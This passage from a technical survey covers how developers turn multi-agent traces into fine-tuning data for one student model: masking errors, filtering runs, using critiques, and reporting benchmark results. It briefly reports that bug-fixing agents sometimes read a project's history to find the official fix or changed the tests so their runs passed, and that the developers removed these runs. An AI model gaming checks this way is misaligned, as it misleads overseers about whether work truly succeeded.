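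The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter models. GAIA here has 103 questions that require several steps of research, BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online, and AIME 2025 has 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Test | Original model, no tools | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 6.8% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| BrowseComp | 0.6% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
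| AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 31.0% | 59.8% |

On the two web tests, nearly all of the improvement came with SFT. Reinforcement learning added 4.8 points on GAIA, or five questions, which is about the standard error of a single score. The 1.1 points it added on BrowseComp are also too few to be sure of. In mathematics, reinforcement learning added 28.8 points and SFT 21.0, so most of the AIME improvement over the original model came from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating the team.

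The SFT gains are not all due to the traces, either. The original model had no tools, and being able to search helps a lot by itself on a research test. A fairer comparison is with other students that started from the same model and were trained only with SFT. On GAIA, WebSailor scored 46.6%, WebShaper 44.6% and WebDancer 35.0%, all after training on ordinary sequences of thought, action and observation. The student trained on the team's traces beat WebSailor by four questions. On BrowseComp it led by 10.0% to 7.2%, which is firmer evidence because the test is much larger. But the students also trained on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the team's traces or of the tags.

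*Chain-of-Agents* reports no ablations of the conversion, meaning experiments that change one element at a time to measure what it contributes. It does not compare tagged traces with the same traces in plain text, or OAgents' traces with a single agent's traces of the same tasks. It also does not train students with any one of the four filters removed, or with the observations left in the loss. The results show that the whole recipe works, but they give a developer who wants to copy only part of it little evidence about which parts matter.

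On ten randomly chosen GAIA questions, the trained model used 24,047 tokens per successful task, 84.6% fewer than the 156,400 used by OAgents. WebThinker, a single model with search tools, used 55,957 tokens on the same questions, 64% fewer than OAgents. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from using a single model, although the trained model used less than half as many tokens as WebThinker.

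The tags and tool formats transferred better to some new tools than to others. The student trained on code and mathematics had never used web search, but it called the tool correctly on the first attempt once the prompt described it. The student trained on web tasks usually failed with the code tool. It called the tool at the right moment but broke its strict formatting rules, which stopped the run. A student can therefore learn when to hand over to another role without learning the exact format that role requires.

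A published run of the trained model on a GAIA question shows how a supervisor's part can read after conversion. The reflection refers to "the agent's plan", as an outside reviewer would. In the verification, the model first writes that the user wants it to "explain why the suggested answer received a score of 4", though no user had asked for this, and then gives the answer a 4. Most likely, the developers had a model write justifications for scores the verifier had already given, and the trained model learned the wording along with the scores. Because the verification starts from the score it is supposed to work out, it is unlikely to catch a wrong answer.

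### A student that replaces the team as teacher

*MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) converts traces from a smaller team. A planner divides the question into parts, a rewriter improves the search query and runs it, and an observer reviews the results and decides whether to continue. All three are Qwen-Max with different prompts. A judge model keeps only the traces with correct answers, which produced 58,000 traces for questions that combine facts from several articles. The training loss leaves out the retrieved text.

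The score was the share of words in the correct answer that also appeared in the student's answer, averaged over six question sets. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 47.6% when prompted to work the way the team did, and 59.2% after SFT on the 58,000 traces. A much larger model wrote the traces, so the gain reflects both a stronger teacher and training on a team's work.

For an earlier stage of training, in which models search for words blanked out of Wikipedia passages, Wu and colleagues needed far more traces than the team of agents could practically supply. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the team's first traces, then used it instead of the team to generate more. They retrained the model when the collection reached 250,000, 500,000 and 1 million examples, and the collection grew to 10 million.

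Adding this stage raised the small model's score from 59.2% to 65.3%, but a 7-billion-parameter model's only from 67.3% to 69.8%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the larger model gained less because a model of its own size had generated the data, which may have lacked diversity. The later traces also contain the observer's checks only to the extent that the first student learned to reproduce them, and each new generation of traces can lose a little more.

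### Training only the choice of the next agent

The student can learn one role in the team instead of replacing all of it. In *Training the Orchestrator*, it learns only the orchestrator's role, which is to decide which agent acts next. The team translates a request in ordinary language into a formal planning problem, which a conventional solver then tries to solve. A validator checks the resulting plan. If the plan fails, the orchestrator reads the problem, the plan, the error messages and the recent history, and picks one of 21 agents to make a repair. Each agent's number is a single token, so the training target for each decision is one token.

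The developers collected traces with GPT-5 mini as the orchestrator and kept only those that ended in a plan the validator accepted. They expanded about 200 of these traces into about 5,000 by rewording the requests and renaming objects, then used another model to remove weak traces. That left 12,000 to 15,000 decisions for training. Three choices are so predictable that the system uses fixed rules for them instead: how to start from an empty or broken problem, what to do about a syntax error, and when to stop.

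The small student succeeded at least as often as GPT-5 mini in the same role, and came within three percentage points of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Orchestration costs fell from 18 cents to 0.4 cents per task, and the number of language model calls fell by 40% to 50%. The specialist agents still run, so these savings apply to a system that keeps its multi-agent team. The validator also stays, so this is the only one of the seven formats that keeps an independent check by design.

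The validator can accept a plan from a run that makes a poor training example. A run can include a useless repair and still end in a valid plan, and the student then learns the repair too. The validator also checks the plan against the formal problem that the team wrote, so if the team misunderstood the request, a valid plan can solve the wrong problem.

In the airline example, this method would train the student to name the worker twice, the supervisor once, and then the worker twice more. The student would learn that someone should review a draft refund, but nothing about fares.

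One model can also learn every role without a merged transcript. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* trains a model on the orchestrator's traces and on the subagents' shorter ones. With single-agent data, the model scored 44% with 17 traces, 59% with 78 and 64% with 290. Training on 17 multi-agent runs gave a higher score than that trend would predict for the same number of training tokens, but with so few runs, the choice of tasks could have affected the result. The trained model has learned to work as a team of copies of itself, and running it that way still requires separate contexts and most of the compute they use.

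### Traces that are too long

Merging several agents' contexts can produce a trace longer than any single agent's context. If a lead agent and three workers use 50,000 tokens each, the merged trace can reach 200,000. *Chain-of-Agents* trained its web models on sequences of at most 32,768 tokens.

A converter also has to put the work of parallel agents in some order. If the second worker's searches come after the first worker's results, the student sees the second worker repeat searches whose answers are already in the context. The second worker repeated them because it couldn't see those results, but the merged trace hides this, so the student can learn to repeat searches needlessly. The converter can remove the duplicates or give each worker a separate example.

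If the trace is still too long, the developer can discard it, split it or summarise part of it. *RepoEviAgent* (Hu and Xing, 2026) does all three with traces of up to 250 turns in which an agent answers questions about software. For student models with a 256,000-token context window, it discards traces that exceed the window and leaves the others unchanged. It splits long traces and has a language model summarise them when the student's window is 128,000 tokens.

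Discarding the longest runs leaves the remaining examples accurate, but the discarded runs are probably the hardest tasks and the ones with the most corrections. Splitting them keeps the text but separates actions from their causes. If the airline trace is split after step 3, the second part opens with an objection to a draft that the student can't see.

A summary can restore the connection. One 20-token sentence saying that a reviewer rejected a refund because nobody had checked the fare class could replace the first four steps, which take up 240 tokens. But if the ticket price was in the booking record and the summary leaves it out, the offer in step 7 contains an amount that appears nowhere in the context, and training on it teaches the student to make up amounts. A converter can catch many such cases by checking that every name and number in the target appears in the context or follows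 from it.

A summary can also include hindsight. A model that summarizes the whole trace can identify which details mattered and may keep exactly those. The student then trains with a hint about what to pay attention to. It won't have that hint in use unless its own software writes equally good summaries halfway through a task, without knowing the outcome.

### The five contributions in each format

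The table compares the seven formats on the five things a supervisor can supply. It shows the most a student could learn from the text of an example, and a student may learn less. An approval can also have an effect outside the text, because developers can use it to choose which traces to keep.

| Format | Correction | Information | Direction | Approval | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
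| Final answer only | Its result | Hidden in the answer | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Supervisor deleted | The new action, without the reason | Lost unless a tool supplies it | The order of the actions | Lost | Lost |
| Objection as own thought | The new action and the reason | A remembered fact, or a prompt to look it up | The student's own plan | Self-approval | Lost |
| Objection as user message | How to respond to one | Available only if somebody sends it | How to follow it | Available only if somebody sends it | Kept only if a separate reviewer remains |
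| Clean solution | The right action, without the repair | A lookup or a remembered fact | The order of the actions, with reasons | Lost | Lost |
| Roles as tags | The new action and the reason | A remembered fact, or a prompt to look it up | A labelled plan | A score the student gives itself | Lost |
| Next agent only | Stays with the other agents | Stays with the other agents | Which agent to call | Stays with the other agents | Kept while the checker remains |

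## Choosing which traces and which tokens to train on

When a trace contains a mistake, developers usually leave it in the context and mask its loss, so that the student reads the bad draft but trains only on what comes after it. If the hasty refund in step 3 stayed in the example as a target, the student would learn to draft hasty refunds. If the developer deleted it, the student would never see a mistake being repaired.

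In the airline trace, masking the draft leaves 140 target tokens, and rewriting the supervisor's objection as the worker's own thought brings the total to 200. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) also trains on both the critique and the revision, and masks the first answer if it is wrong. Its models write all three in one pass. When the critique is that the first answer is correct, the example ends there, so the student also learns when no revision is needed.

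Masking the draft keeps training from making it more likely but doesn't make it less likely, so a student that already tends to skip the fare check may keep skipping it. The masked trace also has no training target right after the booking record arrives, when the fare check should happen. That target has to come from other traces in which the worker checked the fare first.

### Error rate and repair rate

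Suppose a student makes a mistake in a fraction *e* of its tasks and repairs a fraction *r* of those mistakes. Its success rate is

$$P = (1 - e) + e\,r$$

The values below are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

| Treatment of mistakes in the training data | *e* | *r* | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Kept in context, masked | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Kept as targets | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.88 |

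In this example, the student loses four points by imitating the mistakes, and it would have to repair 73% of its errors instead of 60% to regain them. Keeping the mistakes as targets still works better than deleting them, but only if the student repairs more than a third of its errors.

The formula assumes that the student makes only one mistake per task and can still undo it, but a refund that has already been sent may not be reversible. A repair is also harder than a fresh attempt. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) finds that leaving failed attempts in an agent's history reduces its chance of succeeding afterwards. Lowering *e* therefore helps more than raising *r* when a developer can easily do only one of them.

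### Experiments with masking

Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, ran the cleanest comparison, using small agents that analyse satellite data with a large library of tools. A 32-billion-parameter teacher produced 100 successful traces for each of 12 tasks, and many traces included errors and repairs. One group of students trained on every turn the teacher wrote. Another trained on the same traces but masked each turn that triggered an error message or broke a task rule. A third trained on 1,200 error-free traces, whose tool calls people had checked. The test consisted of 176 other tasks.

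| Training data | Accuracy, 4B model | Turns with errors, 4B | Accuracy, 8B model | Turns with errors, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Error-free traces | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| Traces with errors, unmasked | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| Traces with errors, masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

Students trained on error-free traces hit errors more often than the untrained models did, probably because a student with no practice at recovery repeats failed calls, and each repeat counts as another error. The 8B model solved 17 more tasks when it trained on traces with repairs instead of error-free traces, and another 3 with the mask added. The 17-task gain may not come from the repairs alone, because the teacher wrote the reasoning in the error-free traces for calls that people had already checked.

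The mask changed accuracy by seven tasks for the smaller model and three for the larger, which is within the noise of a 176-task test. Its effect on errors is better supported, since the share of turns with errors fell by more than five points in both models. Reinforcement learning then had a much larger effect than the mask, raising the 4B model's accuracy to 65.9% and cutting its share of turns with errors to 6.1%. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same idea at that stage. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward errors in a successful attempt along with everything else, so they withheld the reward from turns with errors. They also did not penalize repairs in successful attempts that scored below average. Without these two changes, accuracy was 2.8 points lower.

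*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested masking on about 18,000 traces of an agent fixing software bugs. A program searched the terminal output for error messages and masked the turn that caused each one. With the mask, an 8B student fixed 42.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set, compared with 40.2% without it. A 32B student fixed 52.6%, compared with 50.4%. Each gain is about two points, or ten bugs out of 500, which is about one standard error. The mask also helped, by 2.4 and 3.0 points, when the students trained without a curriculum that put easy tasks first, and four gains in four comparisons are less likely to be due to chance than any one of them alone.

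The experiment most like a supervisor and worker is STeP, a method that Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) present in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*. It builds its traces in four steps:

1. A 7B student trains on half of a set of expert traces, so that it can at least attempt the tasks.
2. The student attempts the other half of the tasks while a 110B teacher judges every action.
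3. When the teacher finds an action wrong, it marks the action and writes a reflection and a corrected action in the first person, as if the student had noticed the mistake. The environment runs the correction and the student carries on.
4. The developers keep the runs that contain a correction and fully succeed, then retrain the original model on these and the first half of the expert traces, with the marked actions masked.

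The student made these mistakes itself, so the repairs start from situations it actually reaches. Only 708 traces passed the selection. Adding them raised the average score over five test sets by about 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.01 from adding the remaining 2,800 or so expert traces instead.

The mask itself contributed little to that average, and its effect varied by task. It raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08 on simulated shopping and both sets of simulated science experiments. It made no difference on unfamiliar household tasks, and on household tasks like those in training it lowered the score from 0.816 to 0.716, a loss of 14 tasks out of 140. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that the household simulator tolerates wrong actions, so a student that has learned to try more things loses nothing by doing so. A student handling refunds would not have the same room for wrong actions.

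Developers can add deliberate mistakes to traces that lack natural ones. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) trains an agent to find a moment in a long video by zooming into one segment after another. Its training traces include deliberate zooms into the wrong segment, which the mask excludes from the loss, followed by the moves that correct them. In *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), an agent edits an image over several rounds. Only edits that improved the image become training targets, while those that made it worse stay in the context.

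### Finding the wrong steps

Masking the wrong steps requires knowing which steps were wrong. Error messages are easy to use for this, but they show only whether the software could run an action. The airline worker's draft is well-formed text that raises no error, so a mask based on error messages would keep it as a target.

Error messages also cause false alarms. An agent fixing a bug usually starts by reproducing it, which produces an error if it works. Tao and colleagues therefore exempt errors that come from reproducing a bug or running test files. Each new kind of task needs its own exemptions. For example, an airline agent hasn't made a mistake if it tries a second spelling of a customer's name and gets "not found".

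A language model can judge steps that raise no error. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* had Claude Sonnet 4 label every step of 5,000 failed bug-fixing runs as good, unnecessary or harmful, for $660. On 444 steps that humans also labeled, the model found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. The prompt told it to imagine the shortest correct path and compare each step with that, so it could easily judge a reasonable search too harshly for looking in the wrong file.

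Masking with these poor labels still helped on failed runs. Students trained only on failed runs fixed 28.5% of bugs without the mask and 29.7% with it. Using the judge's labels to mask successful runs as well did harm. A student trained on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs fixed 32.2% of bugs when only the failed runs were masked and 29.4% when both were. That 2.8-point drop is larger than the 1.1 points by which two training runs with different random seeds typically differ. Successful runs probably contain fewer real mistakes, so more of what the mask removes is useful work, including the exploration that led to the fix.

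In a team's trace, the supervisor's objection marks the turn before it as wrong. This catches the airline draft, which error messages miss. However, the labels depend on the supervisor's judgment. If it approves a bad draft, the draft stays a training target, and if it objects to the tone of a correct answer, the mask removes that answer. An objection can also arrive several turns after the mistake, so masking the previous turn hides the wrong one. Chen, Xu and colleagues discarded runs in which the teacher had marked many errors, because the teacher makes mistakes too, and they acknowledge that its corrections are not always appropriate.

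If software can check whether an action is correct, the developer can replace a wrong action instead of masking it. *GeoDisaster* (2026) does this for a team of agents that analyses disaster imagery. It keeps the situation in which an agent erred, substitutes an action that passes automatic checks, and trains on that action. In the airline trace, the developer would replace the draft refund with the fare lookup, which would give the model a correct action to learn at that step. Masking doesn't provide one. The edited trace no longer shows an agent repairing a mistake, so the developer still needs some masked traces too.

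### Keeping only successful runs

Most training pipelines keep the runs that pass a final check and discard the rest, according to *FailForge* (2026). This method is simple and removes bad examples. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a student model trained on 5,000 successful runs fixed 30.9% of bugs, and adding 5,000 failed runs without a mask lowered that to 28.5%.

Runs that pass a final check can still teach the student bad habits. Tao and colleagues found that their teacher sometimes read a project's version history to find the official fix, so they removed that history before collecting traces. They also dropped about 500 successful but low-quality runs, such as those in which the agent had changed the tests. With less data, the student's score rose from 40.4% to 41.0%, which is only three more bugs fixed.

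A multi-agent run can succeed because a later agent made up for an earlier one's mistake. *GeoDisaster* warns that imitating such runs teaches an agent to tolerate violations. If the airline's supervisor routinely fixes careless drafts, nearly every run succeeds, and the success filter keeps those drafts as training data for a student that has no supervisor.

The filter also discards the most runs from the hardest tasks. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* draws on a dataset of 25,000 runs, about 61% of which failed. For two of the 12 training tasks in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, the teacher failed all 100 attempts. With hints based on its failures and the known solutions, the teacher raised its average success rate from 23.5% to 69.3% and succeeded more than 50 times on each of those two tasks. The student never sees the hints, so using these runs risks training it on privileged information.

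### Using parts of failed runs

A failed run can still contain mostly good steps. When people checked 20 traces for *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. Adding failed runs with the harmful steps masked raised the student's score from 30.9% to 32.2% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.4 to 2.3 points). The larger dataset has twice as many runs, so the gain measures the value of data that a success filter would discard. Using that data requires running a judge to identify the harmful steps.

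Tao and colleagues got a similar result without a judge. When they also trained on 4,000 runs in which the agent had opened the right files but failed to fix the bug, the score rose from 41.0% to 42.2%. The same approach would keep an airline run in which the worker looked up the correct fare rule and then misread it, preferably with the final answer masked.

How much a student learns from failed runs seems to depend on its size. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained students to carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. A 32B student trained on 2,500 failed runs from DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 16.1%, not far below the 20.6% it reached with 8,100 successful ones. An 8B student scored 3.5% with the failed runs and 10.5% with the successful ones. The smaller student may be less able to separate the teacher's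 methods from its mistakes.

A failed run can also be the starting point for a repair. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026) cut a model's wrong solutions to mathematics problems at the halfway point and had the same model continue from there five times. They kept the continuations that reached the right answer, masked the first half and trained on the second. With the same number of examples, this scored 0.3 to 3.3 points higher than training on successful solutions, across all seven test sets and both model sizes. However, the method doesn't locate the mistake. If a solution went wrong only in its second half, the first half was sound, and the example teaches ordinary problem solving rather than repair.

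Chen, Pi and colleagues also argue that recovery data keeps helping as the dataset grows, whereas successful solutions stop helping, but their results support this only in part. As the data grew from 8,000 to 10,000 examples, the 7B student's score on the AIME 2025 competition problems fell from 35.3% to 30.0% with successful solutions and from 40.0% to 33.3% with recovery data from a single round. The score rose, from 37.7% to 43.3%, only when the data included a second round, built from attempts that had failed again after the first cut. The variety of the mistakes may therefore matter more than the number of repairs.

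These experiments use only text. Doing the same with an agent requires restoring its environment to the halfway point, which is easy if the agent has only done two lookups but impossible once it has issued a refund.

A run that fails its task can still fulfil a different request. *AgentHER* (2026) writes a new request that the run fulfilled, and accepts it only if the tool results support every fact in the request and two separate model judges agree that the run satisfies it. For example, an airline run that found the fare rule but never resolved the refund could be relabelled as an answer to a customer who asks whether the ticket is refundable. If every attempt at a task fails, *FailForge* diagnoses the failures and uses the diagnosis to generate a new run that passes the check. Relabelling reuses the existing actions, so it takes less computation than generating a new run, but it doesn't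 produce a successful example of the original task.

### Favouring traces with corrections

Selecting for repairs seems reasonable if they are valuable, and *Chain-of-Agents* does so by increasing the share of traces with a low first score and a right final answer. But more mistakes alone do not seem to help. Yang and colleagues compared the longest and shortest successful runs by the same teacher on the same hard tasks. The longest runs averaged 3.8 turns with errors and the shortest 2.7, yet students trained on the longest runs scored slightly lower (for the 32B model, 12.7% compared with 13.9%). They describe no error mask in this comparison, so the extra mistakes were probably training targets too. This is a reason not to select for errors without masking them, but the comparison does not show whether masked errors would help.

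### What filters on efficiency and style remove

Selecting short, efficient runs can produce a weaker student. Yang and colleagues collected 8,100 successful runs from each of four teachers on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest teacher, scoring 69.4% on the test set, and its runs in the training data averaged 3.8 turns. Its 32B student scored 15.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3% and averaged 7.3 turns, but its student scored 20.6%.

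Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a teacher inspects a file or folder before acting on it. Such inspections preceded 13.4% of DeepSeek's actions and 2.5% of Claude's. A strong model can often guess what a file contains without inspecting it, but a student that copies this behaviour will guess less accurately. In the airline example, a teacher might recognise a basic fare from its booking code and offer credit without a lookup.

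A masking experiment supports this explanation. When Yang and colleagues removed the loss from turns that inspect a relevant file, the 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 17.2%. The score fell less when they removed the loss from the same number of random turns (19.1%) or from less relevant inspections (19.7%). A filter or judge that treats lookups as wasted steps can therefore remove some of the most useful training targets.

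Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, scored successful bug-fixing runs on efficiency (few repeated errors and few steps for the task) and style (varied actions and frequent use of earlier tool results). The 7B student was too weak to fix many bugs, so Han measured its loss on traces held out from training. A lower loss means the student better predicts the teacher's text.

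Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 runs lowered the loss by almost 13%. Choosing the highest-scoring runs instead of random ones lowered it by less than 1% at 500 and 1,000 runs and by 3.6% at 2,000. Dropping the style score made almost no difference, and ranking runs by repeated errors alone worked about as well as ranking them by the full score. Keeping only successful runs was no better than sampling at random from a pool in which about half had succeeded.

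The 3.6% gain was measured on test traces in the top tenth by the same score, which makes it less impressive. On randomly chosen test traces, the two students trained on 2,000 runs had nearly the same loss, 0.394. On the lowest-scoring traces, the student trained on the selected runs did worse, at 0.427 compared with 0.419. The filter seems to have made the student better at predicting tidy runs and worse at predicting messy ones. When an agent gets an error and tries something similar, it may be stuck in a pointless loop or making a repair that takes two attempts, and Han's score penalizes both. Loss on a teacher's text also doesn't measure whether the student would recover from its own errors.

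### Training against the student's likely mistake

Since masking never lowers the probability of a mistake, some developers use mistakes as negative examples instead. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, take each step of an expert trace and have the student propose four actions of its own in the same context. They discard any that match the expert's and keep the one the student is most likely to write. Training then minimises

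$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{p_\theta(a^- \mid s)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right]\right)$$

where *s* is the context, *a*⁺ the expert's action and *a*⁻ the student's. The reference *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the student before this stage, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the student comes to favour the expert's action over its own by a wider margin than before. An ordinary SFT loss runs alongside to keep the expert's action probable in absolute terms.

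In simulated customer service for a shop, a 9B student succeeded 21.7% of the time after SFT and 41.4% with this method. The method also rewrites each trace in several formats, but SFT on the rewritten traces reached only 23.8%, so most of the gain comes from the contrast. Reinforcement learning with full attempts at the task reached 40.0%, but each training step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 1.6 times for the contrast.

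This method also detects mistakes wrongly, because it treats any valid action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. If the student checked the fare rule before the booking and the expert did the reverse, training would lower the probability of a valid action. The method also works only in contexts from the expert's traces. It lowers *e* in the formula but gives the student no direct practice at the repairs that determine *r*, so the student still needs traces that contain mistakes to practice those repairs.

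## Carrying the correction over: the corrected action, the reason for it, and whose mistake it was

When a supervisor rejects a draft, the student can learn the action that should have replaced it, the reason the draft was wrong, or both. In the airline trace, the corrected action is the fare-rule lookup in step 5 and the reason is the objection in step 4. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much each helps the student, using a method they call Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT).

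### How CAFT builds its examples

The student works alone, and a supervisor reviews its runs afterwards:

1. The untrained student attempts each training task 16 times.
2. The supervisor, a model called Gemma 4 31B, judges every turn. It has information about the right solution that the student never gets, and without it the trained students scored 7.5 points lower on average.
3. For each wrong turn, the supervisor writes a one-sentence critique in the first person and the exact action the student should have taken.
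4. Each judged turn becomes a separate training example.

Let *h* be the history before a turn, *a* the student's action, *c* the critique and *ã* the corrected action. The symbol ρ stands for a flag, a fixed user message saying that a coach has marked the last action as a mistake. The context *q* and target *y* of each example are then

$$(q, y) = \begin{cases} (h,\; a) & \text{if the action was right} \\ (h \circ a \circ \rho,\; c \circ \tilde{a}) & \text{if it was wrong} \end{cases}$$

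where ∘ joins two pieces of text. A right turn trains the student to repeat its own action. A wrong one stays in the context, and the student trains on the critique and the corrected action.

In the airline example, the context would be the request, steps 1 to 3 and the flag. The target would be "I drafted a refund without checking the fare class", followed by the fare-rule lookup. CAFT combines two ways of converting an objection, because a user message signals an error but the student has to write what the error is. The corrected action replaces the mistake rather than repairing it, so these examples would not teach a student what to do about a refund it has already sent.

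After training, the student has no coach or flag and never has to criticise itself, so any benefit must appear in its ordinary actions.

Correct turns get a tenth of the weight of incorrect ones in the loss, because they make up most of a run and at a higher weight the student mainly learns to copy itself. On a customer-service test, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered one student's success rate from 46.6% to 39.4% and another's from 60.3% to 54.7%. Leaving out correct turns lowered the second student's rate from 60.3% to 53.2%. Zeng and colleagues attribute that drop to training only on contexts with a flagged mistake, whereas most turns in actual use have none.

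### What the reason adds

The customer-service test was τ²-Bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, changes database records and must follow a written company policy. Zeng and colleagues used its airline and retail tasks and held out 60 for evaluation. They also used WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must buy an item that meets a request, and held out 100 requests. Each student attempted every held-out task 16 times.

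They compared four kinds of training example, all built from the same runs and annotations. The table shows each one for the airline's hasty refund.

| Training data | Context | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected action | Steps 1 and 2 | The fare-rule lookup |
| Correction after the mistake | Steps 1 to 3 and the flag | The fare-rule lookup |
| Critique only | Steps 1 to 3 and the flag | What was wrong with the draft |
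| Full CAFT | Steps 1 to 3 and the flag | What was wrong, then the lookup |

The results below are success rates in per cent. Gemma 4 E2B, Gemma 4 E4B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B are small models, and Gemma 4 31B is the supervisor, which trains on critiques of its own runs.

| Test | Training data | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | None | 24.5 | 42.4 | 47.8 | 65.1 |
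| τ²-Bench | Corrected action | 35.9 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 66.7 |
| τ²-Bench | Correction after the mistake | 37.0 | 49.3 | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| τ²-Bench | Critique only | 42.6 | 53.2 | 59.3 | 69.4 |
| τ²-Bench | Full CAFT | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 | 69.4 |
| WebShop | None | 43.1 | 42.1 | 24.3 | 53.1 |
| WebShop | Corrected action | 54.6 | 59.2 | 31.6 | 59.6 |
| WebShop | Correction after the mistake | 55.9 | 58.0 | 37.1 | 57.9 |
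| WebShop | Critique only | 60.3 | 59.5 | 54.8 | 60.4 |
| WebShop | Full CAFT | 65.3 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 61.0 |

Training on the corrected action raised success by 8.4 points on average, and full CAFT raised it by another 8.4. By these numbers, a conversion that keeps the supervisor's corrected actions but deletes its reasons would get about half of the total gain.

Keeping the mistake in the context accounts for little of the difference. When the corrected action was the only target, adding the mistake and the flag to the context raised scores in five cases and lowered them in three.

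Training on the critique alone beat training on the correction alone in all eight cases, by 5.0 points on average. This is surprising because the student trained only on critiques never practises the right action for the turns it got wrong. It learns to explain a mistake when a coach flags one, and this must have changed how it acts without a coach, because it then makes fewer mistakes.

Zeng and colleagues do not explain why this happens. One plausible reason is that a corrected action is often a tool call containing one customer's booking number, while the critique states the rule the student broke, which also applies to other customers. The critique also tends to imply the right action. "I drafted a refund without checking the fare class" leaves little doubt about what to do, so the critique-only student isn't learning from the reason alone. The comparison also does not control for the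 amount of text the student trains on, which differs across the four kinds of example.

Nemotron on WebShop has a large influence on the averages. Without it, full CAFT's lead over corrected actions falls from 8.4 points to 5.6, and the critique's lead over the correction falls from 5.0 to 3.1. Each test has 60 or 100 tasks, so a gap of two or three points in a single case could easily be chance. The direction of the gaps across the eight cases is more convincing than any one gap, but the cases are not independent experiments because they share a supervisor and two sets of tasks.

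Gemma 4 31B improved by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop by training on its own critiques. The supervisor therefore may not need to be a stronger model, as long as it has information about the solution that the student lacks.

### Copying the supervisor's own runs

An alternative is to have the supervisor do the tasks itself and train the student on its traces. The supervisor, Gemma 4 31B, outperformed all three smaller students before training, so its traces should be good examples. The table compares training on these traces with CAFT and, for τ²-Bench, with an equal mix of the two.

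| Test | Student | Untrained | Supervisor's traces | CAFT | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 50.4 | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| τ²-Bench | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 60.1 |
| τ²-Bench | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 53.3 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 19.1 | 65.3 | Not run |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 16.4 | 62.6 | Not run |
| WebShop | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 15.0 | 58.9 | Not run |

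On WebShop, every student performed worse after learning to copy the supervisor than it had with no training. In the failures that Zeng and colleagues describe, the student kept searching for new items until it ran out of turns, without buying anything. They conclude that the students had learned how the supervisor explores but not when it stops. A trace contains many searches and only one purchase, and its text may not show why the supervisor decided to buy. The training set had only 100 shopping requests and a single supervisor, so the drop may not be typical of WebShop, but it shows that a teacher's success rate does not guarantee useful traces.

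On τ²-Bench, the supervisor's traces beat CAFT for both Gemma students, and an equal mix of both kinds of data did best of the ratios tested. Nemotron did best with CAFT alone, and adding any share of supervisor traces lowered its score by about four points. The Gemma students come from the supervisor's model family, which may make its traces easier for them to copy, though nobody has tested that explanation. The training settings also differed, since the runs with supervisor traces on τ²-Bench used a learning rate more than three times as high.

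### Repeating the process

A trained student makes different mistakes from an untrained one, so Zeng and colleagues ran the trained students again, annotated the new runs and trained a second time. On WebShop, the second round of training improved all four students' scores, by 5.3 points on average, and raised Nemotron's from 58.9% to 69.8%. On τ²-Bench, the two small Gemma models gained 1.6 and 3.1 points, while Nemotron lost 1.5 and Gemma 4 31B lost 4.0.

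They also used CAFT as preparation for reinforcement learning, in a single test with Nemotron on τ²-Bench. After 300 steps, the run that started from CAFT scored about five points higher on held-out tasks than the runs that started from the untrained model and from the supervisor's traces. It matched the best score of the run that started from the untrained model after about 60 steps. Starting from the supervisor's traces gave higher rewards during training than starting from the untrained model, but no advantage on new tasks, which suggests that the student had memorised solutions to the training tasks.

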